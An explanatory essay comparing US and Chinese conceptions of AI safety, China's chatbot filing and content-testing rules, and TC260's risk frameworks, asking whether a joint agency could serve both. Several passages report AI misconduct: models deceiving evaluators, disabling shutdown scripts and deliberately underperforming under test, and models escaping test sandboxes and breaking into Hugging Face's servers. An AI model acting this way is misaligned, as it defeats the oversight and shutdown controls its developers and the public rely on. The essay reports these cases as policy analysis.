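# What the United States and China mean by AI safety, and whether one agency could serve both

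## The question and the words it turns on

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. American and Chinese officials have used the phrase, or something close to it, in laws, technical standards and summit statements, but not always to mean the same thing. Chinese rules have dealt mostly with what AI systems write and show, and with social stability and the authority of the state. In American and British debate, the phrase came to refer to the fear that people would use AI to kill on a large scale, or that nobody could stop an AI system.

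In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but they announced the talks under different names. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, which the Chinese text does not use.

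Talks and a warning line fall far short of a standing institution. If the two governments went further and founded an AI agency together, which risks would it cover?

### Scope and depth

An international body's mandate is the list of subjects it may deal with and the powers it has over them. The mandate's scope is the set of risks it covers, and its depth is how much it obliges members to do about each one. An agency that published a yearly report on everything from deepfakes to engineered viruses would have wide scope and almost no depth. One that dealt only with engineered viruses, but could send inspectors into AI companies, would be narrow and deep. The usual compromise proposal, an agency for only the very worst risks, is about scope, so two governments could accept it in full and still disagree about whether the agency may inspect anything.

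The September warning line has the same problems of scope and depth. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that two months after the agreement, public materials did not say what qualifies as a reportable incident (scope) or what either side should do after an alert (depth). It cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

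A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in late 2022, was one. China's top models had passed it by January 2024, according to a Chinese evaluator cited in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). A mandate over "frontier models" would therefore cover different models each year without anyone amending it.

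Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage from the misuse or behaviour of an AI system. An example of misuse would be a small group getting a model to guide it through making a contagious virus. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop or correct, and it does not require anyone to intend harm. An example would be an AI agent that is told to shut down but copies itself to rented servers abroad and carries on working.

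Content security means keeping a model's output within legal and political limits. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, gives an example in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). When asked about democratization in Taiwan, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu answered that there was no such thing. Judging by the sample test questions that accompany a Chinese AI standard, this is close to what the standard would treat as a safe answer.

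### Anquan

Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". A translator has to choose one of the English words, and that choice often determines what an English reader thinks a Chinese policy is about.

English-speaking engineers distinguish safety from security by who is harming whom. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a short version of this distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings and security concerns the harm its surroundings do to the system. Zhao, who works on computer security at Wuhan University, describes a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker gets past the check on software updates and changes a threshold in the car's perception system. This security breach invalidates the safety claim. If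 the review documents call everything an "anquan problem", the reviewers may go back over the list of hazards and never ask what an attacker could do. Zhao proposes reserving anquan for safety and using anbao (安保) for security, without changing the names of existing laws and standards.

Better translation would help engineers more than diplomats, because it would distinguish hacking from accidents but not political speech from mass death. Zhao's test counts what a system does to its surroundings as a matter of safety, so a government that regards a chatbot's answer about Taiwan as harmful could classify it as a safety problem, along with the engineered virus.

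Official translations do not help much either. TC260 is China's main committee for cybersecurity and AI standards. The English version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses "AI safety risks" in the introduction and "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" in the first principle. Organisations that describe China's generative AI standards in English also use different words. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology titled its overview *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, while Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, wrote of "AI security standards" in its newsletter, AI Safety in China.

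The context often shows whether anquan means safety or security. In July 2024, the Communist Party leadership called for what the official English text translates as "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Neither translation specifies which risks the Party had in mind, but the clause appears alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and the document deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan infers that anquan here refers to large-scale threats to the public, not censorship. Where the context is unclear, he writes "safety/security".

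The same ambiguity could easily end up in an agreement. Both sides could sign, in good faith, a joint text committing them to warn of "serious AI safety incidents" in English and of serious AI anquan incidents in Chinese. A Chinese official might then reasonably ask whether a foreign chatbot spreading banned political material counts.

### What the words around anquan show

In January 2026, Guo and Zhang tried to measure the difference in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, which compares official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. The texts include laws such as the EU's AI Act, executive instruments such as President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and strategy documents such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The paper gives these examples but no full list.

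They moved a window fifteen tokens wide along the texts, a token being a word or a fixed phrase such as "high risk", and counted how often two terms fell inside the same window. They then compared the count with chance, using a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$NPMI(x,y)=\frac{\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 when the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 when neither appears without the other.

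These are the highest-scoring neighbours of "safety", or of anquan in the Chinese texts. The last column shows roughly how many times each term occurs.

| Texts | Neighbouring term | Score | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 83 |
| EU | security | 0.319 | 93 |
| US | robustness | 0.383 | 1 |
| US | reliability | 0.342 | 1 |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 9 |
| China | evaluation or testing | 0.226 | 7 |
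| China | rights and interests | 0.225 | 5 |

Guo and Zhang read this as three different ideas of what AI policy is for: certifying a product in Europe, tuning an engineered system in the United States, and keeping society stable in China. They call the result "structural incommensurability" and argue that technical adjustment cannot bring the policies into line, because the three governments use the same word for different things. If that is right, a joint agency would be in trouble from the start.

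The last column gives reason for caution. A single mention of a word falls inside about fifteen successive windows, so the 135 windows listed for "stability" amount to about nine mentions. "Robustness" has fifteen windows, so it appears about once. The finding that Americans treat safety as an engineering property relies heavily on two words that each occur about once in the American corpus. Anquan has the opposite problem, because it is so common that a great many terms will appear beside it. The published scores imply about 6,200 windows in the Chinese texts, and anquan is in 2,294 of them, or 37 percent.

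Word counts also can't establish what "stability" refers to. The Chinese word, wending (稳定), can describe a calm society or a server that does not crash. Guo and Zhang take it to mean social order. That is plausible, since "society" also appears often near anquan (357 windows), but the counts alone don't confirm it. A separate problem is that some of the American texts, including Executive Order 14110, come from an administration that has left office. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

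Guo and Zhang concede that policy texts state an ideal and may not match enforcement. Word counts are also limited evidence about the prospects for a joint agency, because they measure what officials write about most. A government can write mostly about social order and still want to be warned when someone is using an AI model to build a virus. The study supports the modest claim that Chinese official texts tend to use anquan alongside terms for social order and administrative procedure, but it does not show that the two governments cannot recognise a narrower danger in common.

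### Who speaks for each government

On the Chinese side, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most direct power over AI companies, which must file a model with it before they can legally launch the model. TC260 writes the technical standards, but not independently of the CAC. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of TC260's second AI framework under CAC guidance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Other offices handle diplomacy. The foreign ministry published China's wording of the September agreement, and a commerce ministry spokesman announced the first AI dialogue, held within the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Sheehan notes that several parts of the Chinese state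 compete for the lead on AI.

The White House sets US policy, and the Treasury has done most of the talking. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that it left out chip export controls. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) covers a November interview in which Bessent described what the Shenzhen summit had produced on military AI. He also played down his differences with the Commerce Secretary, whose department is responsible for chip controls, over how tight those controls should be. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. American states pass their own AI laws but take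 no part in talks with Beijing.

A finance ministry and a trade ministry have led the talks so far, and neither writes AI safety standards. Who takes the permanent seats would probably affect the agency's scope as much as any definition in its founding text. A Chinese delegation from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would be made up of people who work on content security every day, while one from the commerce ministry might care more about chips.

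### No single Western or Chinese view

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a Manila Times report on the September summit, describes Trump as repeatedly dismissing the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and Xi Jinping as insisting that the technology must develop under human control. The two presidents' positions do not fit a simple division between a West worried about catastrophe and a China worried about speech.

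Americans disagree about what "safety" covers. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The Blueprint counts discrimination and bias among the harms that safety should prevent, while the bill was about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Chinese scientists disagree too. According to Sheehan, at a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Wen Gao, who heads a major AI laboratory, called human-level general AI a distant possibility, while the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao argued for urgently moving research towards safety.

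Outside observers of China disagree partly because they look at different evidence, and Sheehan and Alex Colville may each be right about theirs. Sheehan follows scientists and Party documents and sees growing concern about extreme risks. Colville, who wrote the China Media Project article, starts from the CAC's standards, which list political content as the first risk, and warns against "imagined convergence".

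The European Union fits neither camp. Under its AI Act, a company that wants to sell a "high-risk" system must first show that it meets set requirements, much as a maker of medical devices does. The law treats threats to fundamental rights as a harm, alongside threats to health. The word counts are more reliable here, since "health" appears 83 times in the European texts and scores higher beside "safety" than any other term. The Act also bans some uses of AI, even if the system works as its makers intended, kills nobody and obeys its operators. Wang gives facial recognition as an example.

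## Content security in Chinese AI rules

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to filter the training data, test the model's output and file the model with the CAC, the internet regulator. Officials then test the chatbot with their own questions.

The duty to file depends on a service's audience. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes ordinary chatbots and image generators. They exempt companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public. The measures therefore cover a weak chatbot on a public website but not a very capable model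 that a laboratory keeps for its own staff. Someone worried about loss of control would probably base the duty on capability instead.

### Filing

Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed the filing process in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The first of the two filings, for the algorithm, is largely a formality. For the second, the company submits a report on its own security tests, its user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, which officials or outside testers use to question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and tries again, sometimes more than once. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026),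 in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe a "dual filing" requirement, so the basic arrangement seems to have lasted.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many firms now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews fit Sheehan's account better, since officials get access to a model before launch and can keep it offline. One of the lawyers pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and resubmit. The CAC publishes only successful registrations, so outsiders don't know how many companies are stuck in the process.

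The number of successful filings has grown quickly. Bit Wise reports 190 filed models in August 2024. The total was 346 services the following March, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and 1,245 on 31 October 2026, according to a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had only registered with a local office, which is enough for an app that calls a model someone else has filed. Filing may have become easier, or more companies may be applying. The head of the CAC promised in August 2024 to make the process cheaper for companies.

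China's rules also cover foreign products. Apple's AI features completed filing for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If a service based abroad breaks the 2023 measures, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that China blocks Western chatbots.

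### How the rules accumulated

China's AI rules began with the algorithms that choose what people see online. Rules in force since March 2022 cover news feeds, short videos, search and shopping. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that companies may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and must let users turn off personalised recommendations. Services that could sway public opinion also had to file their algorithms within ten working days after launch, so filing began as a record of services already running.

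A second set of rules, on "deep synthesis" (software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people), took effect in January 2023. The rules dealt mainly with authenticity, and they extended the filing requirement to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's product.

In April 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, the government published a stricter text, the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. It required generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values", a Party list of twelve ideals including prosperity, harmony and patriotism, and banned anything that might upset economic or social order. The final measures, in force since 15 August 2023, are milder. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that companies must take effective steps towards goals that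 the draft had required them to meet in every case, and that a proposed fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) was removed. The final measures kept the requirement to reflect the values, along with bans on inciting subversion or separatism and on undermining social stability.

The 2023 measures also require providers to label generated images and video under the deep synthesis rules. Separate measures on labelling followed in 2025.

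In 2026 regulators turned to how chatbots affect their users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the measures on human-like companions that took effect on 15 July. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users how long the conversation has lasted. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The measures also introduce an assessment, required before launch and again when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, but regulators can also order a service to close.

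That spring, regulators also introduced ethics reviews for risky AI work. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CAC also sought comments on draft rules for digital humans.

These are all departmental rules. China still has no national AI law, and nobody has announced a date for one. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reports that in March the legislature planned only more research on such a law. By May the cabinet wanted to speed up a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, repeated that aim and promised safety standards for AI's whole life cycle.

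### The 31 risks

The rules do not specify how a company shows that its model respects core socialist values. The method is in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), subtitled "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services" in one English translation. TC260 put the standard forward, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it as a "recommended" standard, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. But its introduction lists support for filing among its purposes, so a company that ignores it takes a risk.

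An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The last column of this table shows the number of risks in each group multiplied by the minimum number of test questions the standard sets for each risk.

| Group, in the standard's order | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information | 400 |
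| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | intellectual property, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | physical or mental harm, defamation, privacy | 140 |
| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | badly inaccurate medical or financial answers | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the bank must hold at least 2,000, so the company decides how to distribute the rest.

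Only the first three of the 31 entries are explicitly political: subverting state power, harming national security or the national image, and separatism or undermining social stability. Most countries restrict terrorist propaganda and some kinds of obscenity, and an American or European regulator would recognise nearly everything in the later groups. Fraud has no entry of its own, though the entries on false information and breaches of business ethics come close. The standard deals with children separately from the list. For example, it requires services suitable for children to let guardians limit their time online.

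Two governments could both list "terrorism" as a shared risk and still test for different things. The sample questions that the China Media Project examined treat some academic research and public art as possible "terrorism or extremism", and advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The questions are a commercial supplement to the standard, partly written by a body that was central to drafting it, so they are good evidence of how insiders read the standard but are not part of its text.

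None of the 31 entries mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which TC260 covered in a separate document, its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The standard does require companies to take some ordinary computer security measures, such as checking models for backdoors and keeping the systems that train a model separate from those that run it.

### A model takes the test

Testing starts with the training data. A company must reject any source if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" content. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean.

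To test the model itself, the company prepares three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The 2,000-question bank tests whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse to answer. The third has at least 500 that it should not refuse, including questions about China's system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that refuses every question about China will fail.

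Suppose a company tests an imaginary chatbot, using the smallest samples the standard allows.

| Check | Sample | Needed to pass | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | at least 900 | 931 | 924 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | at least 900 | 942 | 937 |
| Refusals of forbidden questions | 300 | at least 285 | 294 | 288 |
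| Refusals of permitted questions | 300 | at most 15 | 24 | 12 |

On the first attempt the chatbot passes three checks easily but refuses 24 permitted questions, or 8 percent, when the limit is 5 percent. Missing one threshold is enough to fail. The engineers make it less cautious and test it again. It now refuses only 12 permitted questions, and although it also answers a few more of the forbidden ones, it stays above 285 and passes. Had that number slipped to 284, it would have failed again for the opposite reason. (The company also needs the right paperwork and labels.)

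The thresholds are averages over all the risks, so a model could fail completely on one risk and still pass. The forbidden bank needs only 20 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. If a model answered all 20 questions about separatism and refused the other 480, it would have refused 96 percent of the bank and would pass on a typical sample. The CAC's own testers would presumably be stricter.

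An average score makes some sense for defamation or bias, where the harm grows with the number of bad answers. It makes very little sense for catastrophic risk, because a single working recipe for a contagious virus is unacceptable even if the other 999 answers are safe. To adapt the Chinese test to catastrophic risk, a joint agency would have to change the scoring method as well as the questions.

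It is also unclear how closely practice follows the standard. Bit Wise found no official account of what the CAC's testers look for, though every insider interviewed expected content security to be "front and center". CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated the standard, questions how far companies will follow such guidelines while they rush to release new models.

Tests of finished products suggest that the political controls work. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese, using accounts set to New York. The chatbots repeated official wording when asked about one-party rule or the current leadership. The China Media Project got less uniform results when it asked three models in English for Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised government policy, while Alibaba's recommended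 some but also promoted government initiatives.

### Why stability counts as safety

The official reason for controlling AI content begins with a broad idea of national security. In *China releases first white paper on national security*, Fan (2025) reports that the final aim of China's approach is to keep the people secure, that its "fundamental task" is political security, and that national interests guide it. The Chinese government's white paper (2025) calls national security the "cornerstone of steady and sustained progress in Chinese modernization". On this view, people are safe and prosperous because the country is stable, and the country is stable because its political system is secure. A chatbot that persuaded millions of people to distrust that system would therefore endanger them, even if it never gave anyone dangerous instructions.

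Critics think the argument uses the public's name to protect the Party. The Tribune's *China's new national security, White paper reveals paranoia* takes "political security" to mean preserving the Communist Party's system "at all costs". Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing fears chatbots could lead people to question the Party. The China Media Project treats the controls themselves as a danger. It cites the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who counts AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion among the catastrophic risks. On that view, a joint agency that endorsed China's list would add to one of the risks it was supposed to reduce.

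One reply is that the critics describe an earlier stage of Chinese regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the rules on AI companions, then still a draft, as a move "well beyond" content controls and towards addressing wider social harms. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* makes a similar point about emotional dependence and manipulation. The final text supports this reply only in part. It adds protections against suicide and addiction but keeps the political controls. In Latham & Watkins' summary, the list of banned content still opens with national security, subversion and separatism. The rules also ban "historical nihilism", the Party's name for accounts of its past that it rejects.

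Another reply is that the controls have limits, because Beijing also wants a strong AI industry. Semafor notes that some officials hesitate to regulate too much in case China falls behind, and the softening of the 2023 draft suggests the same concern. This weakens the claim that the Party puts control above everything else, but not the claim that the purpose of the political items is control.

Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system built to control speech could later become a "formidable instrument" for dealing with risks from frontier models. The CAC already has access to models before the public does and can delay their release until developers fix them. To use that power to guard against engineered viruses, it would need testers who know biology and a rule that also covered models unavailable to the public.

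## Catastrophic risk in Chinese policy

The catastrophic risks missing from China's content standard appear in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and suggests countermeasures. TC260 published the first version in September 2024, two months after Party leaders called for AI oversight at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, and has updated the framework every September since.

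### From a future scenario to reported incidents

TC260 mentioned both weapons and loss of control in version 1.0. Geopolitechs likens that version to a "declaration" and version 2.0 to an "instruction manual". The table sets out the main differences between the two versions on catastrophic risk.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge | AI could help malicious actors learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons | Extremists could get such knowledge through a model's retrieval functions; developers should keep sensitive data out of training |
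| Loss of control | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | This might follow a sudden leap in intelligence; people should keep the final decision and have "circuit breakers" |
| Grading | The idea of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk, judged by three factors |

On weapons, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed admission that training a modern model inevitably gives it some dangerous knowledge. Keeping sensitive data out of training solves only part of the problem, because a model with retrieval looks up documents while it answers. A chatbot that had never seen a text on nerve agents could still find one and explain it, so developers would also have to restrict what the model can look up.

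TC260 wrote in version 1.0 of its framework that it could not rule out a future AI competing with humans for control. Version 2.0 added "preventing loss of control" to the framework's principles, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

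TC260's framework grades AI risk on five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A powerful model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff has few users, so only the other two factors could give it a high grade. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading scheme into a formal standard. The grade such a model receives will depend partly on how that standard weighs intelligence against scale.

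TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The preface warns that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn to improve themselves, and that this could outpace human foresight and control. The principles call for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risk, in the same sentence that makes promoting innovation the "first priority".

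Version 3.0 also treats loss of control partly as a present problem. TC260 still lists escape from human control among AI's possible wider effects on society, but it now lists related behaviour among the defects of existing models. It says these models may seize permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, and others that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into other people's computers to improve their scores.

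That last case closely resembles an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models escaped their isolated environment, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers.

TC260's list of technical risks also includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. By that definition, American chip policy is an AI safety risk. A joint agency that adopted the whole list would have to deal with the trade dispute as well as threats such as engineered viruses.

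### Advice that can become law

The framework is not law. When announcing version 2.0, the CAC called it a "technical document" of TC260. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview about version 3.0, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that companies do not have to follow the framework but regulators can use it as a yardstick. A company that ignored it might therefore have trouble with the CAC without breaking any rule.

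Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0. Some of them were in force by October 2025, but the examples Sheehan and Singer give concern the labelling of AI-generated content. That shows how quickly China can introduce standards when regulators already want them, but it is little evidence of what regulators would do about weapons.

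Officials have also described how checks might work under version 3.0. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a national radio report. But Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, said China still urgently needed routine professional testing, both of models' safety guardrails and for backdoors in open-source components.

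Regulators have gone further on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines telling developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines come closer to a rule about loss of control than anything in the filing system, though the term would cover an agent that deletes a customer's files as well as one that copies itself abroad.

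### Who tests for these dangers

Britain and the United States founded government institutes to test frontier models. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing universities and research centres, with Tsinghua University at its core. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Yao and some of the others had warned about extreme risks for years.

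CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself, and Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions. CnAISDA may not keep this role. In 2025, Geopolitechs expected a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy. That organisation was established in Shanghai in 2026, and TC260 names it in version 3.0 as a platform for cooperation.

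Some of CnAISDA's members do test models. Singer and colleagues report that these members' tests cover risks ranging from answers that harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. One member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, published detailed results in July 2025 as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The laboratory tested leading models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It set two thresholds for each danger. Crossing the "yellow line" calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing the "red line" means suspending development or deployment.

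No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled research. Most models crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line.

This design suits catastrophic risk much better than the content test's average scores do. But the laboratory set the red line itself, and no Chinese authority has promised to stop a model that crosses it. The results are also old. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

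Chinese developers have published little about when they would hold a model back. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, could find no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. Such a framework typically sets out which dangerous abilities would make a company restrict a model. The American company xAI, by contrast, had said publicly that its models should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That threshold may be a poor one, but outsiders can criticise it because it is public.

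Chinese commentators sometimes welcome dangerous abilities in Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, celebrates the Zhipu model GLM-5.3 for scoring 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same month, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models with strong hacking abilities could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Testers in a joint agency would have to issue the same warning for the same score, whichever country the model came from.

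Chinese standard-setters and AI companies also differ on self-improvement. TC260 calls for vigilance about it, while Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the approach "a very plain idea".

### The statements of November 2026

The life-cycle safety standards that the state planning agency promised on 3 November would cover development as well as deployment. That matters because a catastrophic accident could happen before a model's launch, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, found no timetable. Without a published draft, it is unclear whether the standards will address hacking attempts and biological weapons or mostly training data.

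On 16 November the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI internationally. The essay, signed Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website republished the passage eleven days later.

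The essay's recommendations are much less dramatic. Qing wants AI to remain under human control but does not call for slowing its development. Since broad agreement is unlikely soon, the essay proposes that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Qing counts extinction among the dangers that no country can handle alone but does not include it among these first subjects, so the proposal is almost the reverse of an agency confined to catastrophic risk.

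An earlier commentary on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026), addresses the Hugging Face incident directly. Zhong argues that an AI system may eventually do something unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe, because an agent can combine hundreds of harmless steps into something its designers never imagined. This is a good argument against relying on content security. Zhong then blames the incident on America's market-led approach and its weak attention to safety.

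### Law, advice and opinion

People who think Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging often cite all this material together. It looks less impressive when sorted by how much it requires anyone to do.

| Evidence | Status | What it asks for on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding rules | Nothing specific |
| Guidelines on AI agents, 2026 | Official guidance | An ability to detect and stop improper behaviour |
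| Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | Technical advice | Many precautions, none compulsory |
| Third Plenum clause, 2024 | Party instruction to the state | An oversight system, with the risks unspecified |
| Life-cycle standards, November 2026 | Promise | Nothing yet |
| Qiushi essay, November 2026 | Party commentary | Human control, with no duties for companies |
| Shanghai laboratory's tests | Expert research | Suspension at a red line, with nobody to enforce it |

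The courts do not fill the gap. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the official commentary expects more care from developers and providers as systems become more autonomous. The threat of liability gives companies some reason to be careful, but it is a weak defence against the worst cases, because a company that helped cause an epidemic could not compensate its victims.

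### A real change, or a message for foreigners?

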